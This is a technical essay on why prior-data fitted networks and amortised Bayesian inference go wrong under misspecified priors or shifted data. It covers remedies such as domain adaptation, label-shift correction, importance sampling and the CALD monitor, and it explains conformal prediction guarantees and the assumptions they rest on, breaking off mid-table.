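Suppose a model forecasts bus delays. Across its training routes, the average delay is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 minute, and individual journeys vary around their route's average with a standard deviation of 1 minute. A new route runs 6 minutes late on average. About one training route in a billion would run that late or later.

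Two different things can now go wrong. The first affects even an exact Bayesian. After n journeys whose delays average 6, the posterior for the route's average delay has mean 6n/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1):

| Journeys | 95% interval | How often such an interval contains 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5–5.5 | 11% |
| 30 | 5.5–6.2 | 81% |
| 300 | 5.9–6.1 | 94% |

(The last column covers all the samples the route might produce, including those that don't average exactly 6.)

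The error here comes from the prior, since the computation is correct. More data fix it because the normal prior gives every value at least a little probability. If the designer had cut the prior off at 3 minutes, the interval would be 2.6–3.0 minutes after three journeys and 2.97–3.00 after thirty. Nagler (2023) proves a general version of this in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. When the truth lies outside the prior, the posterior predictive distribution converges, under some conditions, to the distribution inside the prior closest to the truth in KL divergence.

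The second failure occurs in the network, because training pushes it towards the exact posterior only on the kinds of context set that training produces. After thirty journeys, the exact estimate is 30/31 of the sample mean. Suppose a network follows this rule for sample means up to 4 minutes but treats any higher mean as 4. Only about one training route in 24,000 has a sample mean above 4, so the mistake hardly affects the loss. But on the new route, the network returns an interval of 3.5–4.2 minutes, while the exact interval is 5.5–6.2, and further journeys only narrow the network's interval around 4.

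Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast with MCMC in *BayesFlow 2*, which describes a software library for amortised inference. A sampler that converges returns the posterior of the assumed model, however bad that model is, but a network given data unlike the simulations it was trained on may return something that is not a coherent Bayesian update for that model. Its interval then has no agreed meaning, and no theorem guarantees that more data will improve it.

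### Why a PFN's bias can remain

The first TabPFN trained on tables of up to 1,023 rows, yet its predictions kept improving on larger ones. Nothing in its training explains why it should still approximate a posterior at those sizes. Nagler therefore sets Bayes aside and treats the trained network as a fixed rule that turns a dataset into a forecast. For a given task, the error of the forecast has two parts:

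forecast − truth = (forecast − average forecast) + (average forecast − truth)

The average is over all datasets of that size that the task might produce. The first bracket is chance variation, and the average of its square is the variance. The second bracket is the bias.

The variance shrinks because no single observation matters much in a large context set. If replacing one of n observations can change the forecast by at most L/n, then n independent observations together move it by about √n × L/n, or L/√n. In a transformer, the attention weights sum to one, so with bounded inputs each observation gets a weight of roughly 1/n. Nagler proves the result for a one-layer transformer with any finite weights. Even an untrained transformer's forecasts would therefore stabilise as the context set grew, so the stability of a forecast is not evidence that it is right.

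The bias depends on the value the forecasts converge to as answers accumulate. Suppose a traveller takes the fast train 90% of the time when it costs no more than the slow one, and this share falls in a straight line to 10% when it costs £10 more. A simple rule forecasts the traveller's choice from the share of fast choices among earlier questions where the price difference was within £3 of the target's. If the price differences are spread evenly from £0 to £10, the forecast for a free upgrade converges to 78%, because it averages over differences from £0 to £3. More answers make the forecast more stable but don't correct the gap from the true 90%. Narrowing the window to 50p would give 88%.

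The bias disappears entirely only if the window keeps shrinking as observations come in. Nagler shows that any predictor whose bias vanishes on a rich enough class of tasks must similarly end up depending only on observations close to the target. For example, a second traveller might behave exactly like the first when the supplement is close to zero but differently when it is high. If the forecasts for a free upgrade are right for both travellers in the long run, they must end up the same, so the travellers' answers about expensive trains can't keep affecting them.

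Attention gives more weight to observations that resemble the target, but the combined weight of the others does not fall to zero as the context set grows. So there is no reason to expect the bias to vanish, although it may become small if the later layers use attention's output well.

Nagler measured TabPFN's bias and variance on 500 simulated datasets with five inputs. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of observations. The squared bias fell until there were about 1,000 observations, roughly the size of the largest training datasets, and then levelled off above zero. When he gave the network only each target's nearest neighbours (22 out of 1,000 observations, or 60 out of 10,000), the bias continued to fall and the variance was slightly higher.

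The same formula would keep three observations out of five, so it offers little in the few-shot case. To be right about every possible function, a forecaster has to rely on observations close to the target, and five observations seldom include one. The forecast therefore has to draw on distant observations and on assumptions about how they relate to the target. If every traveller's choices did follow a straight line, answers about a £10 supplement would be informative about a free upgrade, and a forecaster that ignored them would be wasting data.

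### Making real data resemble the simulations

Since many networks train on simulated data and then meet real data, one idea is to make the two look alike to the network. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, tested this on networks that estimate a parameter θ. One part of such a network compresses the dataset x into a few numbers, its summary s(x), much as a neural process pools its context set into a code. A second part turns the summary into a posterior. Domain adaptation adds a penalty to the usual loss:

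L = E[ −log q(θ | s(x)) ] + λ × distance between the summaries of simulated and real data

The first term needs simulated datasets because their θ is known. The penalty compares simulated datasets with real ones, but doesn't require θ for the real ones. Elsemüller and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty. One directly measures the distance between the summaries of simulated and real datasets. In the other, a classifier learns to distinguish real summaries from simulated ones, while the summary network learns to produce summaries that the classifier can't tell apart.

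Their first experiment estimated the two means of a Gaussian from 100 observations. The exact posterior is available for this problem, so the two failures can be separated. When the prior was wrong, all the networks did poorly compared with the exact posterior under the same wrong prior, so much of their error came from extrapolation. Domain adaptation made the error worse. When the researchers instead corrupted some of the observations, both versions of domain adaptation had much lower errors and better calibration than the standard network. They also did better on both measures than the exact posterior, which is computed as if the corrupted values were genuine.

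When the noise in the data was larger than the model assumed, the direct distance gave slightly better estimates than the standard network but was poorly calibrated. The classifier version failed badly, but it still performed well on simulated data, so the usual checks would not have revealed the problem.

The second experiment recovered images of handwritten digits from blurred versions. The table gives the error of the recovered images, where lower is better. (The penalty weight λ is 0.1 for the classifier and 0.01 for the direct distance.)

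| Mismatch | Standard network | Noise added in training | Adaptation, classifier | Adaptation, direct distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from another dataset (wrong prior) | 0.252 | 0.312 | 0.344 | 0.312 |
| More blur than assumed | 0.169 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.134 |
| 10% of pixels turned black or white | 0.326 | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.266 |
| Two rows of pixels turned black | 0.326 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.264 |

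As before, adaptation helped when something had interfered with the data and did harm when the quantity being estimated was itself unusual.

In the late bus example, adaptation makes the new route's summary resemble those of the training routes, whose delays average about zero. Ignoring the six minutes is right if a faulty clock added them, but if the route really is late, adaptation removes the only evidence against the network's prior. The six-minute average is the same in both cases, so someone has to know the cause before deciding whether to adapt.

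Raising the penalty strength λ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the direct-distance method's error on the blurred images from 0.134 to 0.323, nearly twice the standard network's, because the summaries lost most of their information. The method also needs many real datasets before training ends (49,920 in the first experiment and 1,000 in the second), so it can't be applied to one person's five answers.

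### Correcting for changed base rates

One kind of mismatch has an exact remedy. Suppose that a forecaster estimates the probability P that some claim is true, that a share π₀ of such claims were true in its training data, and that the share is now π. If true claims still look the way true claims did in training, and false ones the way false ones did, the evidence is worth as much as before and only the prior odds have changed. (This condition is called *label shift*.) Dividing out the old prior odds and multiplying by the new ones gives

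logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

where logit p = log( p/(1 − p) ). For instance, a forecast of 0.60 from a system trained with 25% true claims becomes 0.82 if half of all claims are now true, and 0.33 if only a tenth are.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) applied this to a language model that answers questions using retrieved facts, which may be wrong. A small classifier estimated the probability that each candidate answer was correct, and the researchers adjusted this estimate for π, the share of contexts that were correct. They built a benchmark that pairs each question with different versions of the facts: correct, incomplete, wrong, or a mix of correct and wrong. One context in four was correct and complete.

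They then varied the π they supplied. Expected calibration error was lowest when π matched the true share of 0.25 (0.029 with one language model and 0.054 with another), and it rose steadily as π moved away in either direction. This is weaker support for the correction than it appears, because the classifier had also trained with a share of 0.25, so the correction was zero at the best setting. The experiment confirmed that supplying a wrong base rate makes a calibrated forecast less accurate in its probabilities.

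Two other experiments test an actual change. The first mixed right and wrong contexts in different proportions and supplied the true share of right ones each time. With a tenth of the contexts right, the system's score (correct answers minus wrong ones, as a percentage) was 26 points above the best existing method with one model and 11 points above it with the other. This score measures decisions rather than calibration. The second experiment used an outside dataset in which only 11.4% of the documents were unaltered. Calibration error was again lowest at the true share, but it remained high: with one of the models, the classifier gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. The label-shift assumption failed because the documents differed from the training facts in more than how often they were right.

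The correction works on a single forecast, but the new base rate has to come from elsewhere because it can't be estimated from one context set. The correction also has to be applied to the quantity whose base rate changed. In the earlier example of eager and indifferent people, the shares of the two types changed, so correcting the odds of the types gives the right forecast after one yes, 0.567. Correcting the forecast by the overall rate of yeses instead gives 0.61.

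### Is this context set unusual?

Even if nobody knows what has changed, the model might be able to detect that something has. Kühmichel and colleagues describe a standard check of how typical the summary of the real data is among the summaries of simulated datasets. A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which extends the number of standard deviations from the mean to several correlated quantities. Training can include an extra loss that makes the summaries roughly Gaussian, which makes the distance easy to interpret.

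This check works with a single context set. Three journeys on the late bus route average 6 minutes, and the averages of three journeys have a standard deviation of 1.15 minutes across the training routes. The new route is therefore 5.2 standard deviations from the training mean, so the check would flag it, but it would not show which of the two failures to expect. A route whose three journeys average 2 minutes is only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean. One training route in twelve is at least that extreme, so the check would not flag it.

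A biased context set can look ordinary. The film viewer likes half of what she sees but is only a quarter as likely to report a dislike as a like, so on average four in five of her reports are likes. Under a uniform prior over people's tastes, every number of likes from 0 to 5 is equally common among training sets of five reports. Four likes is therefore as typical as any other count, and no check based on that count could single her out.

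If 200 viewers like her each sent five reports, about 80% of the reports would be likes. That is some 12 standard deviations above the 50% expected from training, so something is clearly wrong with the model. But the batch can't show whether the viewers' tastes or their reporting habits are unusual, because either could produce the same records.

### Repairing the posterior with the likelihood

When the model's likelihood is available, one can correct the network's posterior for a flagged dataset by *importance sampling*. Draw values of z from the network, and give each one the weight

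w(z) = p(z) p(C | z) / q(z | C)

so that values the network drew too rarely count for more. For a latent neural process, the decoder supplies p(C | z), as it did for the sequential Monte Carlo method described earlier. A PFN outputs only forecasts for targets, so it has no draws of z to reweight.

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when a few draws carry nearly all the weight. If the network's Gaussian has the right width but its centre is off by one standard deviation, 1,000 draws are about as useful as 370 from the exact posterior. If the centre is off by two, they are about as useful as 18. *Pareto-smoothed importance sampling* fits a Pareto distribution to the largest weights, replaces them with smoother values and reports a number k, which measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. The usual advice is to distrust the result when k is above about 0.7.

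In the bus example with thirty journeys, the centre of the network's posterior is 11 standard deviations from where it should be. No realistic number of draws would reach the right region, and k should give a clear warning. But k can miss other errors. If a network draws only 4s when the pixels are equally consistent with a 4 and a 9, the weights of the 4s may all be similar, in which case k will not reveal the error.

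Importance sampling needs only one context set, of any size, but even when it succeeds, it returns the posterior of the assumed model. For three journeys on the late route, that posterior gives the interval from 3.5 to 5.5, which excludes the true value. With the film viewer's reports, the weights would be nearly equal, because the network has correctly computed the posterior under the wrong model.

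#### Self-consistency training

A related method makes the correction during training. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

p(C) = p(z) p(C | z) / p(z | C)

The left-hand side doesn't contain z, so the right-hand side must be the same for every z. If we replace the exact posterior with the network's q(z | C) and the result varies with z, the network is wrong. The *self-consistency loss* is the variance of the logarithm of the right-hand side over draws of z. After three journeys that average 6 minutes, the exact posterior is centred at 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A network that centred it at 3, with the same standard deviation, would have a loss of 9, compared with zero for the exact posterior.

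Computing this loss doesn't require the true z, so training can include real datasets or any others that the simulator would rarely produce. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, tried it on a Gaussian model with 20 dimensions and 100 observations per dataset. The prior put the means around 0, and they computed the loss on 32 datasets with means around 5. On new datasets with means around 5, the network's estimates of log p(C) were nearly perfect. With means around 8, which neither part of the training had covered, the estimates had a small error.

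Those results used the exact likelihood. When a second network had to learn the likelihood, the results of self-consistency training were mixed, because the learned likelihood is unreliable on unfamiliar data. In a comparison of two models on 10 observations in five dimensions, the method again helped most on data similar to the extra training data, and a bias remained on more extreme data. Kucharský and colleagues measured how well the networks estimated p(C) or ratios of it, so these results don't establish whether the posterior intervals have correct coverage.

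Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, point out that the training loss also determines which datasets a network can learn from. The usual loss averages −log q(z | C) over simulated pairs, so C has to come from the assumed model. The reverse divergence, KL( q ‖ p ), averages over the network's own draws of z, so the context sets can come from any source. In their comparison, networks trained this way predicted much better, with a squared error of 103 against 539 for the usual loss on a nonlinear regression with 25 inputs. But that test used tasks like those in training and measured only the predictions. As the example of the 4 and the 9 showed, the reverse divergence tends to produce a narrow posterior around one peak, so better predictions may come with too little uncertainty.

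After training, a network improved by either method can handle a single small context set if the extra training included similar sets. Neither method could detect or correct the film viewer's bias, because both are designed to approximate the posterior of the assumed model.

### Models of what goes wrong

The remaining option is to change the model so that it allows for errors. The simplest way is to corrupt the simulated training data, for instance with *spike-and-slab* noise, which leaves most values almost unchanged and shifts a few by a lot. In the table of digit images, a network trained this way had the lowest error when random pixels turned black or white, which is close to the noise it had trained on, but it did worse than the standard network when the prior or the blur was wrong.

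Ward and colleagues (2022) also proposed fitting an error model to each dataset, to infer which features of the observed data the simulator fails to reproduce and discount them. This works on a single dataset but usually requires running MCMC for each new one, so inference is no longer amortised.

A model that allows for errors in the data can also discount accurate data. Suppose the bus model includes a 1% chance that a route's clock is wrong by a constant amount, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. After three journeys with an average delay of 6 minutes, the model gives odds of about 700 to 1 that the clock is wrong. The posterior for the route's true average delay then returns almost to the prior, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 2.0 minutes. If the route is in fact 6 minutes late on average, this is worse than having no error model, and more journeys will not help because they all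 use the same clock.

Evidence could replace the designer's guess about errors. Elsemüller and colleagues mention a method by Wehenkel and colleagues that uses real cases with known true parameters to learn how real data differ from simulated data. They add that such cases are hard to obtain in most scientific applications. They are easier to find for people's preferences because some people can answer random questions as well as volunteer examples, as suggested in the previous section. Of the approaches discussed here, only this one could correct a biased context set that looks ordinary, and it does so by using information from outside that set. The model then needs only a single small context set at prediction time.

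A designer can also broaden the synthetic prior. Drift-Resilient TabPFN does this by training on data from causal mechanisms that change over time. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested it on 14 datasets where conditions differed between the context set and the targets. Every shift that had seriously reduced accuracy still did so with the new prior, which made things worse on three datasets. They argue that a monitor should come before a broader prior.

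### CALD, a monitor for batches of targets

Their monitor, Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD), watches for targets on which a PFN has become less accurate. It keeps the context set fixed and uses a separate *anchor set* of familiar cases with known outcomes. It then does the following:

1. Take a batch of 128 targets without outcomes, and record the class the PFN predicts for each.
2. Adjust the PFN's decoder for 50 steps with two aims: predict the anchor outcomes correctly, and disagree with the recorded predictions on the batch.
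3. Record the loss on the anchor set, then restore the original decoder.
4. Do this for 50 batches known to be familiar, to find the normal range of the anchor loss.
5. Do it for the new batch, and raise an alarm if the anchor loss is *lower* than 95% of the normal values.

A low loss triggers the alarm because it is a sign that the batch differs from the anchor set. When the batch is very different, the decoder can change its predictions there without affecting the anchor set. If the two are similar, learning to disagree on the batch damages predictions on the anchor set, so the anchor loss stays high.

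If the batches are exchangeable and all settings are fixed in advance, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%. The main experiments had no such guarantee, because the researchers chose the learning rate for each dataset using examples of the shift they wanted to detect. A fixed rate gave similar detection on average, though. The theorem that the anchor loss falls under a severe shift relies on a condition that failed on all ten benchmarks where the researchers estimated it, though the mechanism behind the theorem was visible on nine.

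Seven of the 14 shifts reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and the researchers called these harmful and the rest benign. Averaging the published rates over each group gives:

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL, another PFN | 95% | 43% |
| The PFN's own top probability | 95% | 55% |

The false alarm rates in the last column are far higher than 7% because that figure applies when nothing has changed. In the benign cases the inputs did change, and CALD responds to changes in the inputs whether or not they cause mistakes. On a bank marketing dataset it raised the alarm at least 98% of the time. Accuracy there had dropped by 4.4 points, just under the threshold, so some of these alarms were arguably justified. Still, monitoring only the PFN's confidence detected as many harmful shifts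 as the better version of CALD, with somewhat more false alarms.

CALD is impractical for a person who has answered five questions, because it needs a labelled anchor set, 50 familiar batches and a new batch of 128 targets. It also assumes that the context set is sound. A biased context set would be present in every calibration run as well as the final one, so comparing them would not reveal the bias. CALD also doesn't cover changes in how outcomes depend on inputs. If a traveller who used to hurry retires and starts taking slow trains, the questions put to her may look the same as before, and only her new answers would show the change.

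## What do few-shot guarantees promise, and which assumptions break them?

A posterior's reliability depends on the prior and the selection mechanism behind it. *Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee that needs no prior. It puts a set of possible outcomes around any model's forecast and sizes the set using the model's errors on known cases.

Suppose an app always forecasts 30 minutes for a commuter's journey. On five journeys that played no part in the forecast, it was wrong by 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 minutes. The largest error is 12, so the app gives an interval of 18 to 42 minutes for her next journey. If her journeys are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, an interval built this way contains the next journey time with probability at least 5/6, or about 83%. This holds for any distribution of journey times, however poor the forecast.

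Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general procedure, *split conformal prediction*:

1. Train a model on one set of data.
2. Take n further cases, the *calibration set*, and give each a score that is large when the outcome disagrees with the forecast. The size of the error is a common choice.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and 1 − α is the coverage wanted.
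4. For a new case, return every outcome whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

The proof uses only ranks. If the n calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable, so are their n + 1 scores. Assuming no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. And the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other n, which is the cut-off. (Ties can only raise the coverage.)

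Step 1 can use any data independent of the later cases, including a PFN's synthetic tables. In the previous section's example, a bus route ran 6 minutes late while the network kept predicting about 4. With nineteen further journeys for calibration, split conformal prediction would give that network intervals with 95% coverage, but they would be wider than necessary because they would have to make up for the network's error.

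### Five cases cannot support 95%

If k is larger than n, no recorded score is large enough to serve as the cut-off, and the set must contain every possible outcome. The highest coverage that a finite interval can guarantee is therefore n/(n + 1). No method that relies on exchangeability alone can guarantee more if its intervals are always finite. Suppose exactly one of the commuter's six journeys, chosen at random, takes an absurdly long time. There is a one in six chance that it is the journey being forecast, in which case the five recorded journeys contain no sign of the delay.

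The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. When the cut-off is the largest of five errors, the actual coverage is below c only if all five errors fall in the lowest share c of the distribution, which has probability c⁵. So 17% of commuters whose app follows this rule get an interval that covers less than 70% of their journeys.

| Calibration cases | Highest coverage with a finite interval | One calibration set in ten gives less than |
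|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 46% |
| 5 | 83% | 63% |
| 9 | 90% | 77% |
| 19 | 95% | 89% |
| 99 | 99% | 98% |

Amortised models have a further problem, because the same few observations must also serve as context. A model usually predicts an answer in its context better than a new one, so its errors on the context set are too small to calibrate with. Using two of five answers as context and three for calibration lowers the limit to 75%.

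*Full conformal prediction* avoids the split. For each candidate outcome y, it adds the new case to the data with y as its outcome, refits the model, scores all n + 1 cases, and computes

p(y) = (1 + number of earlier cases that score at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

The set contains every y for which p(y) exceeds α. Finding it normally takes a lot of compute because the model must be refitted for each candidate y, but a PFN needs only another forward pass with a longer context set. A PFN also ignores the order of that set, which makes it easy to score all the cases in the same way. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) notes that the coverage guarantee applies to an in-context transformer at any sample size, provided the data are exchangeable. But with five observations p(y) is never below 1/6, which is above the α of 0.05 used for 95% coverage, so the set contains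 every possible y. For a traveller choosing between two trains, the set would include both "fast" and "slow".

Researchers have therefore tried to make the sets smaller when the sample allows a useful set. Deng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction*, train an order-invariant transformer with a loss designed for conformal prediction, and report a better trade-off between set size and coverage than existing methods. Waldron (2026), in *CAOS*, combines predictors that each learn from a single labelled example, leaving examples out in turn for calibration. The usual exchangeability argument does not apply to this method, but Waldron proves coverage another way and reports much smaller sets than with split conformal prediction.

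### Calibrating on earlier tasks

If the new task has too few cases, earlier tasks may have plenty. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, use them like this:

1. Divide the earlier tasks into training tasks and calibration tasks.
2. On the training tasks, learn a score. For pictures, a network turns each picture into a vector and averages the few known examples of each class. The score of a label is the distance from the new picture to that label's average.
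3. On the same tasks, train a second network to predict the cut-off. Its input is the scores of a task's few examples, each computed with that example left out. Its target is the level below which, say, 95% of the task's correct answers score, estimated from many extra examples.
4. On the calibration tasks, find how much to add to the predicted cut-offs so that they work on average.
5. For the new task, predict a cut-off from its few examples, add the correction, and return every label that scores below the total.

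The correction in step 4 is the smallest λ for which

1/(m + 1) × Σᵢ Fᵢ( Qᵢ + λ ) ≥ 1 − α

where m is the number of calibration tasks, Qᵢ is the predicted cut-off for task i, and Fᵢ(s) is the share of that task's correct answers that score s or less. Suppose there are 99 calibration commuters, and adding 3 minutes to each predicted cut-off brings their average coverage to 96%. Then 99 × 0.96/100 is just over 95%, so 3 minutes is enough.

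The proof resembles the rank argument, with tasks in place of cases. If the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, it is equally likely to be any of the m + 1 tasks, so the probability of coverage is the average over all of them. To be safe, the formula counts the new task's unknown coverage as zero, so the sum can never exceed m/(m + 1). Coverage of 95% therefore requires at least nineteen calibration tasks, each with plenty of data, instead of nineteen cases of the new task.

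The experiments used pictures from ten new classes, sentences expressing ten new kinds of relation, and the activity of molecules in new chemical tests. Each task supplied 16 examples, or 16 per class. The comparison is with full conformal prediction using the same kind of learned score:

| Data | Target | Full conformal: coverage | Average size | Fisch and colleagues: coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
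| Pictures | 95% | 100% | 10.00 labels | 95% | 3.80 labels |
| Pictures | 90% | 94% | 4.22 labels | 90% | 2.85 labels |
| Relations | 95% | 100% | 10.00 labels | 95% | 1.65 labels |
| Relations | 90% | 94% | 1.84 labels | 90% | 1.39 labels |
| Molecules | 95% | 100% | Infinite | 97% | 3.44 |
| Molecules | 90% | 94% | 3.28 | 92% | 2.62 |

The limit for 16 cases is 16/17, or 94%, so the ordinary method returned every label at 95%. The coverage of full conformal prediction can only move in steps of 1/17, and the first step above 90% is 94%. Its sets at the 90% target were therefore larger partly because they covered more.

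Fisch and colleagues also tried trusting the model's own probabilities, by adding labels in order of probability until the total passed 95%. This gave 4.38 labels and 97% coverage on the pictures, and 2.98 labels and 99% coverage on the relations. So the model was not overconfident here, and conformal calibration made its sets smaller. (Some of the excess is built in, because the last label added takes the total past 95%.)

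The guarantee assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, so the new task could just as well have been one of the calibration tasks. It also assumes that the few examples and the target within the new task are exchangeable. The guarantee holds on average over tasks, as does the calibration of the networks themselves.

### Full coverage for nine, none for the tenth

Suppose nine commuters in ten always arrive within 5 minutes of their forecast, and the tenth always misses it by more than 20. An interval of ±5 minutes meets a 90% guarantee because its average coverage across commuters is 90%, even though it never covers the tenth commuter's journeys. If nothing distinguishes the commuters in advance, a 95% guarantee would require widening everyone's interval beyond ±20 minutes, which is over four times what nine in ten of them need.

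The tenth commuter's first five journeys would normally show that she differs from the others, and a good cut-off predictor would then widen her interval. Fisch and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target for each task separately if the predicted cut-off becomes exact as the number of examples grows. Like Nagler's results on large context sets, this gives no guarantee for five examples. The guarantee on average coverage across tasks would hold even if the predictor ignored the examples.

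Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the same problem in a clinic. A doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as older patients make up for it. A patient would rather have *conditional coverage*:

P( Y in the set | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution and almost every x

When x is continuous, no useful method can guarantee coverage at each x without assumptions about the data distribution. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, proved that any method with this guarantee must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x, even on well-behaved data.

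To see why, suppose every journey that starts within one second of 8:13:27 takes three hours. Recorded data would almost never include such a journey, so the method would return the same interval as it would if these journeys were ordinary. To be right in both cases, the interval has to include three hours. But these journeys could equally have taken four hours, or forty, so it has to include those too. Assuming that journey times change smoothly with departure time would rule such cases out, and a prior over functions makes this kind of assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites several similar results for the mean or median outcome at a given x.

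Perhaps it would be enough to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to do this is to ask for 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of all cases are then misses, and even if they all fell in a group that made up just a tenth of the population, that group's miss rate would be 5%. This requires at least 199 calibration cases and usually produces very wide intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method does better if the groups can be arbitrary.

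If a few groups are named in advance, calibrating within each one guarantees its coverage, which takes nineteen cases per group for 95%. The difficulty returns as the family of groups becomes larger and more varied. One natural family contains every group formed by taking the people within some distance of a given point. With n observations, guaranteeing coverage in every large enough group of this kind is as hard as for arbitrary groups once each person is described by at least 2n + 1 numbers. For five observations, that is only 11 numbers, and the vectors that represent texts have far more.

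### A bound on average loss

Learning theory offers another kind of guarantee, the *PAC-Bayes bound* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). For a model trained on many tasks in order to do well on new ones, it has the form

average loss on new tasks ≤ average loss on the training tasks + task term + environment term

and holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, over the draw of the training data. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) identifies the two sources of error that the extra terms account for: training saw finitely many examples of each task, and finitely many tasks. *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (2017) gives a version in which the environment term disappears as the number of tasks grows, and uses such bounds as training objectives. In *PACOH* (2020) the extra terms are ones that a computer can evaluate. They grow with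 the KL divergence between what the model learned and a starting point fixed before training.

If the model is already fixed and its loss on a task lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that its average loss on new tasks is at most 0.12 above its average on 100 fresh tasks, or 0.04 above its average on 1,000.

But a forecaster can have low average loss without being calibrated. Among the traveller forecasters in the first section, the calibrated one that always stated the base rate scored 0.673, and the overconfident one scored 0.647. Only the overconfident forecaster would meet a guarantee that the average log score is at most 0.65. We could use such a guarantee to limit miscalibration only if we also knew the score of the exact forecast, which nobody knows for real people.

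One can also train for calibration directly. In *Meta-Learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation*, Iwata and Kumagai (2023) adjust a Gaussian process's forecasts with a curve fitted to the task's few examples. They train the system to reduce both squared error and calibration error on the task's other cases. Because they measure calibration error within each task, full coverage on nine tasks cannot offset zero coverage on a tenth. They report better uncertainty estimates than existing methods, but a small calibration error in training does not guarantee a small error on a new task. With enough fresh tasks, a researcher could use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the average calibration error across tasks, but not the error on any particular task.

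### What breaks exchangeability

If the app spreads to another city where half the commuters are of the unpredictable type, the coverage of the ±5-minute interval falls from 90% to 50%. The PAC-Bayes bounds depend on a similar assumption. *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (2022) explicitly assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one environment.

Theoretical results can limit how much is lost when these assumptions fail. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020) bounds the loss when new tasks come from a different environment, with a bound that accounts for the shift between the two environments. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by how much the distribution of the data changes when the new case swaps places with a calibration case. Both bounds depend on the true distributions, and five answers from a new kind of user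 are not enough to estimate them.

The guarantee can fail when a person chooses the examples. Suppose the commuter logs her own journeys, and is only a quarter as likely to log a journey that missed the forecast by more than 10 minutes as any other. If 10% of her logged journeys are that bad, an interval of ±10 minutes covers 90% of the log. But it covers only 69% of all her journeys, because each bad journey in the log represents four times as many journeys as a good one does. Calibrating on more of her log would still show 90% coverage.

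The proof for the method that calibrates on earlier tasks needs weaker assumptions than those stated. It requires only that the new task's examples and target arise in the same way as those of the calibration tasks, and it involves no comparison between the new task's examples and its target. Suppose the calibration commuters also logged their journeys selectively, while their phones recorded every journey to provide the targets. The correction would then account for selective logging by anyone who logs as they did.

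*Examples that depend on earlier predictions.* Suppose the app rates half of all days as reliable and half as unreliable. The commuter takes the train on every reliable day but on only one unreliable day in four. The error exceeds 10 minutes on 5% of reliable days and 40% of unreliable ones. An interval of ±10 minutes covers 88% of the journeys she takes, but would cover only 77.5% if she took the train every day.

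This selection is ignorable for a Bayesian model that takes the rating as an input, because her choice to travel depends only on the rating. It still breaks the conformal guarantee, which relies on exchangeable data rather than a correct model, because the journeys she took are not exchangeable with a day chosen at random.

### Known weights restore the coverage

If someone knows how the calibration cases differ from the new ones, they can weight them. In the last example, each journey on an unreliable day should count four times. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that the guarantee then holds again, with the cut-off for a new case x equal to the smallest q for which

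Σᵢ wᵢ 1{ Sᵢ ≤ q } / ( Σᵢ wᵢ + w(x) ) ≥ 1 − α

Here Sᵢ is the score of calibration case i, and 1{Sᵢ ≤ q} is 1 when Sᵢ ≤ q and 0 otherwise. The weight w(x) measures how common input x is among new cases relative to calibration cases. This weighting requires *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but outcomes depend on inputs as before.

With weights, a small sample supports a weaker guarantee. Nineteen logged journeys would typically include four on unreliable days, for a total weight of 15 + 4 × 4 = 31. A new unreliable day adds a weight of 4, which is 11% of the new total of 35, so a finite interval can guarantee at most 89% coverage. Guaranteeing 95% on such a day takes about 48 journeys instead of 19.

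The weights usually have to be estimated. *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) trains a network on many pairs of situations to estimate the weights for a new pair, and shows that coverage depends on how good the estimates are.

Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, address the estimated weights together with the problem that a guarantee on average can fail for a particular calibration set. Their method multiplies each case's weight by a random number and computes the resulting miss rate at every possible cut-off. It does this many times, then picks the smallest cut-off at which 95% of the draws meet the target. The table shows how often a calibration set led to a true error rate above the target, where the aim is 5%:

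| Test | Posterior that ignores the shift | Weighted, guarantee on average | Weighted posterior |
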